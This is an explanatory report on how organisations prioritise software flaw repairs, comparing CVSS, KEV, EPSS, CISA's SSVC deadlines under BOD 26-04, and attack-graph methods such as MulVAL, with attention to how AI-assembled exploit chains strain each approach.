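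The limit is reasonable for single flaws, but it means that CVSS cannot score a chain nobody has noticed. The analyst who rates the web server's flaw leaves out what an attacker might do with the password, and can use the chaining rule to include it only after someone finds a login page that accepts the password. Many companies have such a page, but the software maker who sets the base score has no way of knowing that.

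AI could help CVSS here, because if a defender's AI tool demonstrates a working chain, the analyst has the knowledge that FIRST's rule requires and can score it. FIRST's public statements in 2026 seem not to have addressed this. Its January guide discusses neither AI nor exploit chains. Gibson discussed frontier AI after VulnCon, FIRST's annual conference on vulnerability management. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST CEO Calls for Global CVE Collaboration amid AI Vulnerability Tsunami* (2026), he said AI tools strain the usual timetables for disclosing flaws and he wanted AI companies to become CVE Numbering Authorities, but neither point concerns how to score a chain.

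### Whether two analysts give the same score

CVSS works as a common language only if different people describe the same flaw in roughly the same way. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested this with 196 CVSS users in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*. The participants rated common types of flaw under version 3.1, and they disagreed about attack vector, user interaction and whether the damage spread beyond the vulnerable component. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same flaws again, and 68% gave different severity ratings from their earlier ones. Because that figure is a share of people, each of whom rated several flaws, the share of ratings that changed could be a good deal lower.

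Wunder and colleagues found that errors had more to do with the metrics than with the evaluators' experience or knowledge of the documentation, which 30% of participants had never read. Organisations may even out some of the differences between evaluators by involving several people in each rating, and participants reported an average of about ten. Although 85% of participants found CVSS inconsistent, 80% still found it useful.

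Published scores differ too. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared numbering authorities' version 3.1 scores with the NVD's for about 44,000 flaws. For 73% of the authorities, the typical flaw had at least one of its eight metrics rated differently. At VulDB, which differed most among the 20 largest sources, the median was three metrics. Two Microsoft flaws with identical descriptions had four different vectors between them. That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a short description can leave out a real difference.

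The NVD has also compared its ratings with those of individual authorities, apparently using samples of 40 flaws. NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)* (2026) shows agreement on 252 of 320 metric values, or 79%. For the software maker JetBrains, NVD's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for JetBrains s.r.o. as of 06/28/2026* (2026) shows agreement on 228 of 320, or 71%. Both results average about two disagreements per flaw. In one case, JetBrains rated attack complexity as high, but the NVD's analyst found no race condition or secret that would justify it.

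Agreement on more than 70% of metric values is enough for a rough description of how an attack works, but not for a decimal score or a strict deadline at the border of a band. The borders are also approximate, since FIRST set them for version 4.0 by averaging the opinions of five members of a working group of more than 30. Scores for chains are especially prone to disagreement, because Zhang and colleagues found the most disagreement over attack complexity, user interaction and impact, and FIRST's chaining rule depends on all three. In FIRST's example, changing user interaction from passive to none moves the chain from high to critical.

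Zhang and colleagues discussed their results with FIRST's working group, which is now expanding its published answers to common scoring questions. They found that scores had become more consistent since 2025, and they argue that some disagreements are correct. But some of the remaining disagreement will be harder to see because the NVD now rescores fewer flaws, so users will more often see a single score and have no reason to doubt it. When Zhang and colleagues counted a missing NVD score as agreement with the authority's score, as many users would, the share of authorities that typically disagreed fell from 73% to 48%.

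### Whether organisations use the rest of the standard

No published survey seems to cover how many organisations use the threat and environmental metrics, but indirect evidence suggests that few do. The security company Rapid7 (2023) wrote that only one group of metrics had been in practical use before version 4.0, mainly because the optional ones take time and resources that organisations prefer to spend elsewhere. FIRST describes environmental adjustment without threat information as "rare". Many organisations have not moved to version 4.0, which was meant to change these habits. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) reports that version 3 was still the most widely used in 2025, although FIRST says its advice on adjusting scores applies to that version as well.

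Assessing flaws takes substantial time. Participants in the survey by Wunder and colleagues took about five minutes on average to assess each one. At that rate, one person would need about three working weeks to go through the 1,400 flaws that Microsoft patched in October 2026, and longer if the same flaw needed different scores on different machines. FIRST accepts that careful manual analysis is impractical for an organisation with tens of thousands of systems. It proposes automation instead, but that requires an accurate and current record of what the organisation owns and how it is protected. FIRST argues that an incomplete record is better than none. This is true for ranking flaws in general, but a wrong entry can lower the score of a flaw that attackers can reach.

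CVSS's defenders are right that a base score was never meant to measure risk, but blaming users for relying on it is too simple. Zhang and colleagues point out that US government mandates and the payment card industry's security rules depend on NVD data. According to NVD's *Vulnerability Metrics*, the database assesses only base metrics. A company that ranks its repairs by base score may understand the standard and use that score because its auditor will check it.

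## The case for better signals about each flaw

People who hold the third position would still rank flaws one at a time, but by whether attackers have already used a flaw, whether they are likely to use it soon, and whether outsiders can reach the affected machine. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which publishes daily notes on attacks, says that a flaw scored 9.8 in obscure software that nobody attacks is less dangerous in practice than a 6.5 that ransomware gangs use in chains.

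Much of the appeal of better signals is that they save work. A team that fixes every flaw scored 7.0 or higher has to fix more than half of all published flaws, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. The company maintains a rival ranking system, so it benefits from the comparison. But CISA, too, has estimated that attackers have used fewer than 4% of published flaws.

### KEV: flaws that attackers have used

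CISA created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in 2021 through *BOD 22-01*, a binding operational directive that civilian federal agencies must obey. A flaw enters the catalogue if it has a CVE number, there is reliable evidence that attackers have used it, and there is a clear remedy, such as an update. The evidence comes from security companies, researchers, other governments, paid threat feeds and CISA's own work on incidents. CISA adds a flaw within 24 hours of getting such evidence, however old the flaw is.

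The severity score plays no part in this, partly because of chains. CISA explained that some of the most damaging attacks had combined flaws rated high, medium or even low. Attackers used low-scored flaws to gain a foothold, then exploited others to gain more privileges. The agency was therefore citing chains as a reason not to sort by severity years before AI systems could build them.

A flaw can enter KEV only after someone has exploited it and someone else has noticed. That delay matters because attackers are quick. CISA found that attackers used 42% of known exploited flaws on the day of disclosure and 75% within 28 days.

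The catalogue is also small. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (Shimizu and Hashimoto, 2025) reports that it held just over 900 flaws in 2023. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025), by contrast, reports evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 flaws every month. Part of the gap presumably comes from CISA's stricter standard of evidence.

### EPSS: flaws that attackers are likely to use

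The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) is a machine-learning model that estimates the probability that someone will exploit a given CVE somewhere on the internet within the next 30 days. Empirical Security maintains the model and FIRST publishes the scores. The model uses features of a flaw that tended to precede exploitation in the past, such as published exploit code or mentions in security advisories and on social media. Version 3 used more than 1,400 features.

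The current model, version 5, dates from 15 June 2026 and scores every published CVE, more than 318,000 in total. On data from 4 May, Empirical Security measured its performance at 0.633, 23% higher than version 4's 0.514. A perfect model would score 1, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

Two quantities help to explain these numbers. Suppose a team repairs every flaw above some EPSS threshold:

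coverage = exploited flaws above the threshold / all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws above the threshold / all flaws above the threshold

Lowering the threshold raises coverage but usually reduces efficiency, because the team repairs more flaws that nobody attacks. Empirical Security doesn't name its measure, but the description fits one that averages efficiency over all levels of coverage. If so, random guessing scores 0.025 because attackers exploited about one flaw in 40, and version 5's score means that attackers exploited, on average, about 63% of the flaws above the threshold. A team using a single threshold could do better or worse. The figures come from the company that built the model and sells support for it.

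EPSS gives every organisation the same score for the same flaw, even when their risks differ enormously. O'Reilly's *Predict, Don't Enumerate* describes two organisations with the same CVE. One exposes the vulnerable code to the internet, and the other has it on an internal system that accepts input from a single account. The article proposes a local model, trained on an organisation's own network layout, defences and history of attacks. Michael Roytman, a co-founder of Empirical Security, told CSO Online that such models would also have to cover misconfigurations, which have no CVE number and therefore no EPSS score. Models that did so would cover many of the links in network chains, but neither article gives results for a local model.

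### Anthropic's endorsement, and whether the past is a guide

Anthropic endorsed EPSS on 10 April 2026, days after the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. Its *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) advises patching the flaws in KEV first and then relying on EPSS, though it doesn't recommend a particular threshold. Ed Bellis, chief executive of Empirical Security, told CSO Online that he knew of no earlier case of a language model company endorsing a model built specifically for ranking flaws. More than 120 security vendors had already put EPSS into their products, so the endorsement mostly confirmed existing practice.

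In the same guidance, Anthropic predicts that within 24 months AI models will find vast numbers of old bugs and chain them into working exploits. It still recommends EPSS, which scores flaws singly, as a way to make a long queue manageable. To deal with intruders who already have a foothold, it separately recommends measures that don't depend on ranking flaws, such as removing network paths and replacing permanent passwords and keys with short-lived ones.

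The main objection is that EPSS is trained on past exploitation, a stronger version of Houssaini's complaint about lagging data. That exploitation was mostly by human attackers, who had reasons to ignore flaws that were tedious to exploit or useless alone. If AI makes those flaws easy to use, EPSS will underestimate the risk of the flaws that have become more dangerous.

EPSS's developers can reply that a neglected flaw's score can rise the day after someone publishes exploit code for it, even without a confirmed attack. Version 5 is better at recognising such code, and the developers retrain the model, which has gone through five versions since 2021. These measures help if attackers leave public traces before they attack widely, but they help less if an AI agent writes an exploit privately and uses it the same day. The test of version 5 can't show how much these measures help, because its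 data came from less than a month after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Models trained on observed attacks probably also tend to underrate flaws used later in a chain. Many sensors across the internet can record an attack on public web servers, but when an intruder uses a flaw to move between two machines inside one company, only that company may be able to notice.

### A kind of "chaining" that joins criteria

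Shimizu and Hashimoto chain together ranking criteria, although their paper's title could suggest a method for dealing with exploit chains. Their first filter keeps a flaw if it is in KEV or has an EPSS score of at least 0.088. From those, the second selects flaws with a CVSS base score of 7.0 or higher for immediate attention. The method does not represent how one flaw can make another exploitable.

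Shimizu and Hashimoto tested the method on 28,377 flaws published over 13 months, using version 3 of EPSS. It cut the number needing urgent repair from about 16,000 under CVSS alone to about 850, and still caught more than 85% of the flaws that attackers had exploited.

For exploit chains, though, the second filter makes prioritization worse. The remote flaw in FIRST's example of a chain scores only 5.3. If attackers started using it, KEV would move it to the front of the queue, but this method would move it back because of its score.

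The paper also seems to misreport how well version 3 performed. It says EPSS covered 82% of exploited flaws by repairing 45.5% of all flaws, and that CVSS needed 96.1% for similar coverage. The second figure can't be right, since the paper also says only about 57% of flaws are rated high or critical. More likely, 45.5% was the efficiency of EPSS, meaning the share of repairs that went to exploited flaws. The 96.1% was probably the share of CVSS-led repairs that went to flaws nobody exploited, which would make the efficiency of CVSS 3.9%. If so, EPSS needed about a twelfth as many repairs as CVSS for similar coverage, a much better result than the paper reports.

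### SSVC and the new federal deadlines

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) assigns each flaw an action instead of a score. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) designed it as a set of decision tables for different users, such as software makers and the organisations that run the software. An analyst answers a few questions about a flaw, then looks up the action for that combination of answers. In one common version, described in Nucleus Security's *Understanding and Navigating the Requirements of CISA BOD 26-04*, the questions cover exploitation, automation, technical impact, and the effect on the organisation's mission and people's well-being. The possible actions are "track", "attend" and "act".

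A table makes the reasons for a decision easy to see. If an agency disagrees with a deadline, it can point to the answer it disputes, whereas a CVSS score of 7.7 could come from many different vectors. However, a table can't rank flaws that have the same answers.

On 10 June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) made a table of this kind compulsory for civilian federal agencies. One of its reasons is attackers' use of AI, which may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. *BOD 26-04* revoked two earlier directives, according to ExecutiveGov. BOD 19-02 had set deadlines for critical and high flaws on internet-facing systems, and BOD 22-01 had normally allowed two weeks to fix flaws in KEV, or six months for those given CVE numbers before 2021. With BOD 19-02 gone, severity bands no longer decide these federal deadlines.

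The table asks four yes-or-no questions. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* defines them as follows:

- **In KEV:** does the catalogue list the flaw?
- **Publicly exposed:** can strangers reach the affected machine over a public network such as the internet?
- **Automatable:** can attackers reliably automate everything from finding a target to exploiting the flaw?
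- **Technical impact:** does the attacker gain total control of the software, or all the information on the system? If not, the impact is partial.

The answers combine in sixteen ways. In the table below, "check" means that the agency must also investigate whether someone has already broken into the machine.

| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Automatable | Deadline if impact is partial | Deadline if impact is total |
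|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Next system upgrade | Next system upgrade |
| No | No | Yes | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | No | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | No | 14 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and check |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and check |

In the table, the deadline depends on which of the four criteria a flaw meets, although CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that it depends on how many. A flaw that meets only one criterion gets 14 days if it is in KEV, 60 days if it is exposed or automatable, and no fixed date if the criterion is total control. A flaw that meets two gets either 14 or 60 days.

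Deadlines can also get shorter or longer when the facts change. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* notes that an agency can change the deadline by taking a system off the internet. Where the table requires a check, CISA tells agencies in its guidance to save evidence before patching and to look for signs that the intruder moved to other machines. This check is the closest the procedure comes to following a chain, but it starts only after a flaw has entered KEV.

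Agencies must meet the new deadlines from 7 December 2026. FedRAMP (2026), the government's approval scheme for cloud services, will make its own new rules on flaws mandatory on the same date, rather than in June 2027 as it had planned. Cloud providers that miss the date can keep their certification under a corrective plan until 7 March 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it.

Three days may be too little time. The law firm Wiley Rein called the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" in *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), and pointed out that the guidance doesn't cover flaws that have no patch or flaws that attackers are using but that aren't yet listed in KEV. CyberScoop reports that Tod Beardsley, who used to run CISA's KEV section, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. CISA says that postponing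 minor repairs will free the necessary time.

### What happens to a later link

Suppose a flaw on an agency's internal server gives total control to anyone who can already log in with an ordinary account. Outsiders can't reach the server, KEV doesn't list the flaw, and attackers can't reliably automate its use. The repair can wait until the server's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild. If attackers become able to reliably automate the flaw's use, the agency has 60 days to fix it, or 14 days if KEV lists it instead. If both happen, the agency has three days and must also check for a break-in.

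This is a typical later link in a chain, and total control does not affect its first deadline. In the table, partial and total impact always get the same deadline for any internal flaw outside KEV. CVSS would rate such a flaw high, and the similar local flaw in FIRST's example scores 8.5. Replacing severity with the new signals can therefore delay the repair of this kind of link.

If the link is on a machine that faces the internet and the other answers are unchanged, the agency has 14 days instead. The exposure question concerns the machine, so a flaw that only a logged-in user can exploit still counts as exposed when it is on a public web server. The directive therefore handles chains that stay on one exposed machine better than chains that run across a network. If the server were moved behind a firewall, the agency could again wait for the next upgrade, so the table has the same weakness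 as the firewall adjustment in CVSS.

The delay has a reasonable justification. An attacker can't use an internal link in a chain without first getting inside, and the directive concentrates effort on the flaws that let outsiders in. If agencies repair those quickly, many chains will fail at the start. But an attacker can also get inside with a stolen password or a phishing email, and software updates don't close those routes.

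Supporters can also reply that KEV lists a flaw once attackers use it, whatever its score or place in the chain. In August 2026, for example, CISA added CVE-2015-3246, a race condition in the Linux library libuser that ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) describes as "useless to an attacker who has not already landed on the host". Agencies got two weeks to fix it. The flaw's number dates from 2015, so it had been public for about eleven years. It is unclear when attackers first used it, and CISA says a listing doesn't necessarily mean attacks are happening now.

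The reply is strongest when attackers reuse the same links, because defenders can then learn from attacks on others. Human attackers have good reason to reuse what works. An AI agent that can assemble a new chain for each network has less reason to, and each link might then appear in too few attacks for anyone to report it. KEV also can't list misconfigurations or stolen passwords, however often attackers use them. There is some data on the separate question of how much real intrusions depend on low-scored flaws.

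### Whether AI changes the answer to "automatable"

The worked example depends heavily on the automation question. CERT/CC breaks an attack into four steps: finding targets, preparing the exploit, delivering it and exploiting the flaw. The answer is "yes" only if attackers can reliably automate all four. The definition doesn't limit automation to simple scripts, so an AI agent that carries out the four steps without human help should count. Some flaws that once needed a skilled person to exploit them could therefore change from "no" to "yes" even though the flaws themselves stay the same.

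Whether a flaw is automatable is ambiguous for later links in a chain. An attacker can deliver an exploit for an internal flaw only after getting inside the network. If an AI agent breaks into a web server and attacks the internal server from there, it has automated the whole route. But whether it can do so depends on the other weaknesses in that network, so a flaw could be automatable in one agency and not in another. CISA publishes one answer per CVE for everyone, which can't reflect that difference.

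The answers may also be missing. CISA says it publishes them for every CVE through services such as its Vulnrichment programme. But Garrity, in *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA’s Accelerated Remediation Timelines*, found that only 45.8% of CVEs had them when the directive came out, which would leave agencies to judge the rest themselves. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells such answers and says it covers 90%. Still, the 45.8% figure is plausible, because Tenable, another vendor, counted a little over 154,000 CVEs in CISA's data, just under half of the number that EPSS scores.

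In the same data, Tenable found that 61% of the flaws attackers were actively exploiting were marked "no" for automation. So attackers often exploit flaws by hand, and a "no" is weak evidence that they will leave a flaw alone. KEV corrects for this only after the first attacks.

Under a FedRAMP rule called "Assume It's Automatable", cloud providers must treat every flaw as automatable unless they have evidence that it isn't. FedRAMP acknowledges that this goes further than CISA's directive. If agencies applied the same assumption to CISA's table without exceptions, half of the sixteen combinations would disappear, including both that allow a repair to wait for an upgrade. Every flaw would be due within 60 days. The internal link in the example would get a deadline, but so would all the minor flaws that CISA wanted agencies to postpone, which made up about 60% of the total at the large agency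 whose flaws it analysed. CISA's plan to save time on minor repairs therefore depends on "not automatable" remaining a common and correct answer, and advances in AI make that less certain.

### The national database falls behind

All these methods need people or software to keep records of flaws up to date, and NIST can no longer do this for every CVE in the US National Vulnerability Database. "Our ability to keep up is just not there," said Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, in Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, adding details such as severity scores and lists of affected products. That was 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions grew faster. In the first three months of 2026, they were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025.

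NIST's solution, the priority list it adopted in April 2026, is a version of the third position because it puts flaws in KEV first. NIST aims to enrich those flaws within one business day, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It moved unenriched entries published before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It accepts that its criteria may miss some potentially high-impact flaws, and lets users request particular entries by email.

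This is a sensible use of scarce analysts, but it makes chains harder to spot early. A minor flaw in ordinary commercial software may get a full entry only after attackers have used it. Without a reliable list of affected products, a company may not even find out that it has the flaw. The shortage of analysts affects EPSS less because software produces its scores, as Bellis pointed out to CSO Online, but EPSS forecasts don't identify which of a company's machines are affected.

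NIST's August 2026 request for ideas on modernising the database had 30 questions and a deadline of 13 October. ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) identifies one issue as whether present severity scoring systems are sufficient for an AI-driven environment. Poireault reports that the request describes "static prioritization" as increasingly inadequate and calls for a system that is "continuous, contextual, and automated". Context is the difficult part, because a national database can't hold details of how each company's machines connect. It could, however, record in a standard form what access each flaw requires and gives, so that a company's own software could work out which flaws can be chained.

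## The case for scoring attack paths

Researchers have worked for nearly thirty years on software that finds the flaws an attacker could chain. Their main tool is the attack graph, a model of all the attack paths in a system. In a common form, each node is a state or condition, such as "the attacker can run programs on the web server". Each edge is a step between nodes, such as exploiting a flaw or logging in with a stolen password. A step has preconditions that must be true before the attacker can take it, and its results may meet the preconditions of other steps.

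People who hold the fourth position would use such a graph to rank repairs by the attack paths they break. FIRST's rule for chains helps only once an analyst has found a chain, but searching the graph can find chains nobody had noticed. The graph can also include misconfigurations and stolen passwords.

A common assumption is that attackers never lose access they have gained. This assumption, which *MulVAL* (Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel, 2005) calls monotonicity, makes the search for attack paths much easier. Suppose an attacker could gain 30 kinds of access in a network. If access can be lost, there are more than a billion combinations to examine. If access only accumulates, the software can keep a single list of at most 30 items and add to it until no further step is possible, regardless of the order of the steps.

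The assumption is sometimes false. An attack may crash a machine that the attacker needs, or defenders may notice the intruder and shut them out. A graph that leaves out these setbacks overstates what attackers can do. This is the safer mistake when choosing repairs, but it also hides the value of detecting intruders early.

### From hand-drawn graphs to automatic ones

Phillips and Swiler of Sandia National Laboratories set out much of the basic design in *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* (1998). The scanners of the time listed each machine's weaknesses but didn't check whether an attacker could link them. They proposed a system with three inputs: a library of known attacks broken into single steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's skills and tools. The software would work backward from the attacker's goal, looking for steps that achieve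 it, then for steps that make those possible, until it reached the attacker's starting point.

Phillips and Swiler also gave each edge a weight, such as the chance of success, the time needed or the effort. Finding the easiest attack is then the same problem as finding the shortest route on a road map, which computers solve quickly. Because the weights would only be estimates, they wanted to compute every path nearly as easy as the easiest one. A step that many of these paths share is probably a weak point. This is the idea behind a choke point, where one repair breaks many attack paths. The approach was still mostly a design, and they had not yet generated a graph of realistic size.

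Security testers at first drew attack graphs by hand, which was slow and led to mistakes. Sheyner and colleagues automated the work in a 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004). They used model checking, a technique for testing whether a formal model of a system can break a stated rule. Their rule was that an intruder never gets full control of a database server. An ordinary model checker reports one violation, but their modified version found all of them. The resulting graph contained every attack possible in the model and left out anything that didn't help the intruder reach the goal.

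Their example had two target machines behind a firewall and four kinds of attack step. One step exploited a remote flaw that immediately gave an outsider full control of a machine, so a severity ranking would probably have put that flaw first. But repairing it alone left the intruder another way to reach the database, whereas removing any one of the other three steps protected it. Those three included a flaw that required an existing foothold, and an ordinary login between machines that trusted each other, which would not normally have a CVE number. Repairing the remote flaw still helped somewhat, because the other route always set off the intrusion detection system.

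This example took the software about five seconds. When Sheyner and colleagues added two machines, four attack steps and some other complications, the graph grew to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges and took two hours to build. Size was therefore an obvious objection. *An Annotated Review of Past Papers on Attack Graphs* (Lippmann and Ingols, 2005) found that no system had analysed a network of more than 20 machines, whereas a large organisation may have 10,000 to 100,000. It suggested treating each group of similar machines as one machine, and building smaller graphs that cover only the questions defenders need answered.

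MulVAL largely met this objection later the same year. It stores simple facts, such as which programs a machine runs and which other machines it can contact, and applies general rules to work out what an attacker could do next. Because of monotonicity, it needs to derive each fact only once. On an artificial network of 2,000 machines of only three kinds, this reasoning took 15.8 seconds. That excludes scanning the machines for flaws, which took about four minutes on one typical machine but could run on many at once.

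Ou and colleagues also automated much of the data entry. Earlier researchers had usually typed in the preconditions and results of each attack step, which according to Lippmann and Ingols could take an analyst from ten minutes to hours. MulVAL took this information from ICAT, the NIST database that became the NVD. ICAT recorded whether an attacker could exploit a flaw remotely or needed local access, and whether the result was extra privileges, denial of service, or a loss of confidentiality or integrity. So more than twenty years ago, NIST was already publishing a rough version of the data that path-finding software needs.

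ICAT did not specify what information a flaw exposed or what an attacker could alter, so MulVAL could not reason about flaws with only those effects. MulVAL covered 84% of the Red Hat Linux flaws in its source data, but it would have left out the memory leak in the browser chain described earlier, even though such leaks are a standard part of these chains.

Ou and colleagues also tried MulVAL on a real network with about 700 users. The workstations had four known flaws, but only one let outsiders reach the users' files. The other three were in the operating system's kernel and required local access. After the administrators fixed the flaw that outsiders could use, MulVAL found no remaining path, so they could leave the kernel unpatched and avoid restarting the machines.

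One repair had the same effect as four, which is the main attraction of ranking by path. But that conclusion assumed that everyone who could log in could be trusted. An outsider who stole one user's password could exploit all three kernel flaws. MulVAL can represent a stolen password, but only if an administrator thinks to include it. CISA's 2026 directive carries a similar risk because it lets agencies postpone repairs to internal machines.

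### Estimating the chance that a path succeeds

A graph that records only whether a path exists does not distinguish an easy route from a nearly impossible one. Sheyner and colleagues therefore also calculated the intruder's chance of success, assuming the intruder always chose the best next step. Using arbitrary detection rates, they found that the chance of reaching the database unnoticed was 0.2. A sensor on the database server reduced it to 0.16, while a sensor on the connection between the two target machines reduced it to 0.025. The exact figures mean little, but a team can use a graph scored this way to decide where to put a defence as well as which flaw to repair.

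*Security Risk Analysis of Enterprise Networks Using Probabilistic Attack Graphs* (Singhal and Ou, 2011) estimates the risk to a whole network by carrying the likelihoods of attacks through an attack graph. There was still no standard way to combine the scores of individual vulnerabilities in 2013, when *Aggregating vulnerability metrics in enterprise networks using attack graphs* (Homer, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) proposed a model for doing so.

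In an invented example, a company has four flaws and wants to protect its customer database. Flaws A, B and D each have a medium CVSS score of 5.3, and flaw C has a critical score of 9.3. An outsider can get into the network through A, with a 0.6 chance of success, or through D, with a 0.3 chance. Either way, the attacker can then try to exploit B, which has a 0.5 chance of success and leads to the database. C is not on any path to the database.

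Assume that the attacker tries both entries and that success at one step doesn't affect the chance of success at another. The attacker fails to get in only if both A and D fail:

chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − 0.6) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.72

chance of reaching the database = 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36

Now suppose AI makes the steps easier, raising the chances to 0.9 for A, 0.6 for D and 0.8 for B. The table gives the attacker's chance of reaching the database after each possible repair.

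| Flaw repaired | Original chances | Chances raised by AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.768 |
| C (critical) | 0.36 | 0.768 |
| D (medium) | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| A (medium) | 0.15 | 0.48 |
| B (medium) | 0 | 0 |

A team that sorted by severity would repair C first, which would not protect the database. The best repair is B, the choke point, both before and after the change. C might still be worth repairing to protect its own machine, because this ranking counts only harm to the target the company named.

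AI also reduces the benefit of repairing A. The repair removed 58% of the risk with the original chances, but it removes only 38% with the higher ones, because D has become a better substitute. Even after repairing A, the company would be in more danger than it originally was with no repairs. Repairing the choke point doesn't lose value in this way, provided there is no route around it.

Combining path scores is difficult even in this small graph. The path through A has a 0.30 chance of success and the path through D has a 0.15 chance. Treating them as independent gives a 0.405 chance that at least one succeeds, which is too high because both paths depend on B. Software has to track the steps that paths share, and in a large network almost every path shares some.

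### Why long chains gain most

If the links in a chain are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, a chain of *n* links succeeds with probability *p*ⁿ. Raising *p* from 0.5 to 0.8 makes a one-link attack 1.6 times as likely to succeed, a three-link chain about 4.1 times as likely (0.512 instead of 0.125), and a five-link chain more than ten times as likely. If AI makes each step modestly more reliable, a long chain that was unlikely to work can therefore become a serious threat. This is the clearest mathematical reason to think that AI weakens the case for scoring flaws one at a time.

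However, if each link has a 0.8 chance of success, a one-link attack is still more likely to succeed than a three-link chain. Long chains are now a greater concern for a team that has neglected them, but the team has no reason to stop fixing flaws that give an attacker full access in one step.

The result also depends heavily on the links being independent. If half of all attackers could exploit every link and the other half could exploit none, each link would still have a 0.5 chance of success overall, but a three-link chain would succeed half the time instead of one time in eight. If AI then raised the share of skilled attackers to 80%, the chain would be only 1.6 times as likely to succeed, the same increase as for a single link. Real attacks probably fall between these extremes, since an attacker who can do one difficult thing can often do another.

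Dependence between alternative routes can instead lower the attacker's chance of getting in. If D works only for attackers who could also exploit A, it adds nothing, and the chance is 0.6 rather than 0.72. Phillips and Swiler recognised the problem of dependence for attacks that need access to two users' accounts, because an attacker who can get one can often get the other. They suggested treating both as a single step. This works for a few obvious pairs, but someone has to know in advance which steps depend on each other.

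### Where the numbers and the map come from

Phillips and Swiler proposed estimating the chances of success from expert opinion, statistics on past attacks and experiments. Researchers have often derived them instead from the CVSS metrics that already exist for most flaws, which takes less work. But Shimizu and Hashimoto cite research in which CVSS scores correlated poorly with actual exploitation. A graph whose weights come from CVSS can therefore reintroduce the error it was supposed to correct.

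EPSS is not a ready replacement because it forecasts whether anyone will exploit a flaw anywhere, whereas an attack graph needs the probability that an attacker who has already reached the flaw will succeed. For a flaw deep inside a network, the first probability could be tiny and the second close to 1.

This objection weakens the risk estimate more than the ranking. In the invented example, fixing B helps most and fixing C is useless for any chances between 0 and 1. Only the order of A and D depends on the exact chances. A team can therefore learn a lot from a graph with rough weights, as long as the graph's structure is correct.

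Getting the graph's shape right may be harder, because it must include every connection an attacker could use. Lippmann and Ingols considered it almost impossible to work these out with a vulnerability scanner. A firewall can have thousands of rules, and a scan from one address tests only a few of them, so the scanner can miss many connections. They recommended analysing the settings of every firewall, router and similar device instead, which is a large task on a network that keeps changing.

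A missing connection can do more harm in an attack graph than a wrong score does in an ordinary queue. Suppose someone had left the database password on C's machine and the graph did not include it. C would then be a direct route to the database, but path-based prioritisation would put it last. A team sorting by severity would have fixed it first, even without knowing about the password. Giving severity some weight is therefore reasonable protection against an incomplete graph.

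### Choosing the cheapest set of repairs

Making several repairs may cost less than making the best single repair. If repairing B meant replacing an old system, the company could repair A and D instead and get the same result. Minimum-cost hardening is the search for the cheapest set of changes that breaks every path to the target. Those changes can include closing a network connection or removing an account's unnecessary permissions, as well as updating software.

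*Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs* proves that the defender's problem, choosing as few steps as possible while including at least one from every attack path, is equivalent to the standard minimum hitting set problem. No known method solves this problem quickly in all large cases. The paper instead gives a greedy method, which makes the best available choice at each stage, and proves a limit on how far its answer can be from the best one.

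Sheyner and colleagues described an even simpler procedure, which keeps adding the quickest remaining repair until no attack path is left. It runs fast but can include unnecessary repairs. If A takes one day to repair, B takes two and D takes three, the procedure chooses A and then B, although B alone would have been enough. Checking at the end whether each chosen repair is still needed would remove A.

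Patching a few flaws is not always enough. Lippmann and Ingols describe a 2003 study in which Bilar examined single machines running six operating systems, with 129 flaws in total, and found that defenders had to patch all the flaws to reduce the risk substantially. A choke point exists only where an attacker has no alternative. If flaws are as common as recent AI discoveries suggest, an attacker may respond to a patch at a choke point by finding another flaw on the same machine. Blocking the network connection to that machine would stop attacks through either flaw, so path-based prioritisation is most useful when it leads a team to add hard barriers as well as patches.

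### Counting flaws that nobody has found yet

An ordinary attack graph contains only known flaws, so a network can look safe just because its other flaws haven't been found. Ou and colleagues addressed this by adding hypothetical flaws to MulVAL's analysis and checking whether the network stayed secure. For a network of 1,000 machines running 20 kinds of program, testing a flaw in each program in turn took 12 seconds, and testing flaws in every pair of programs took 273 seconds.

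Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2010) proposed a measure of network security called k-zero-day safety. A zero-day is an unknown flaw, which defenders have had no chance to repair, and *k* is the smallest number of different zero-days that an attacker would need to reach a target. A higher *k* means a safer network, because an attacker is less likely to have several suitable flaws at the same time. The measure avoids the dispute over probabilities because it doesn't require estimating how likely each flaw is.

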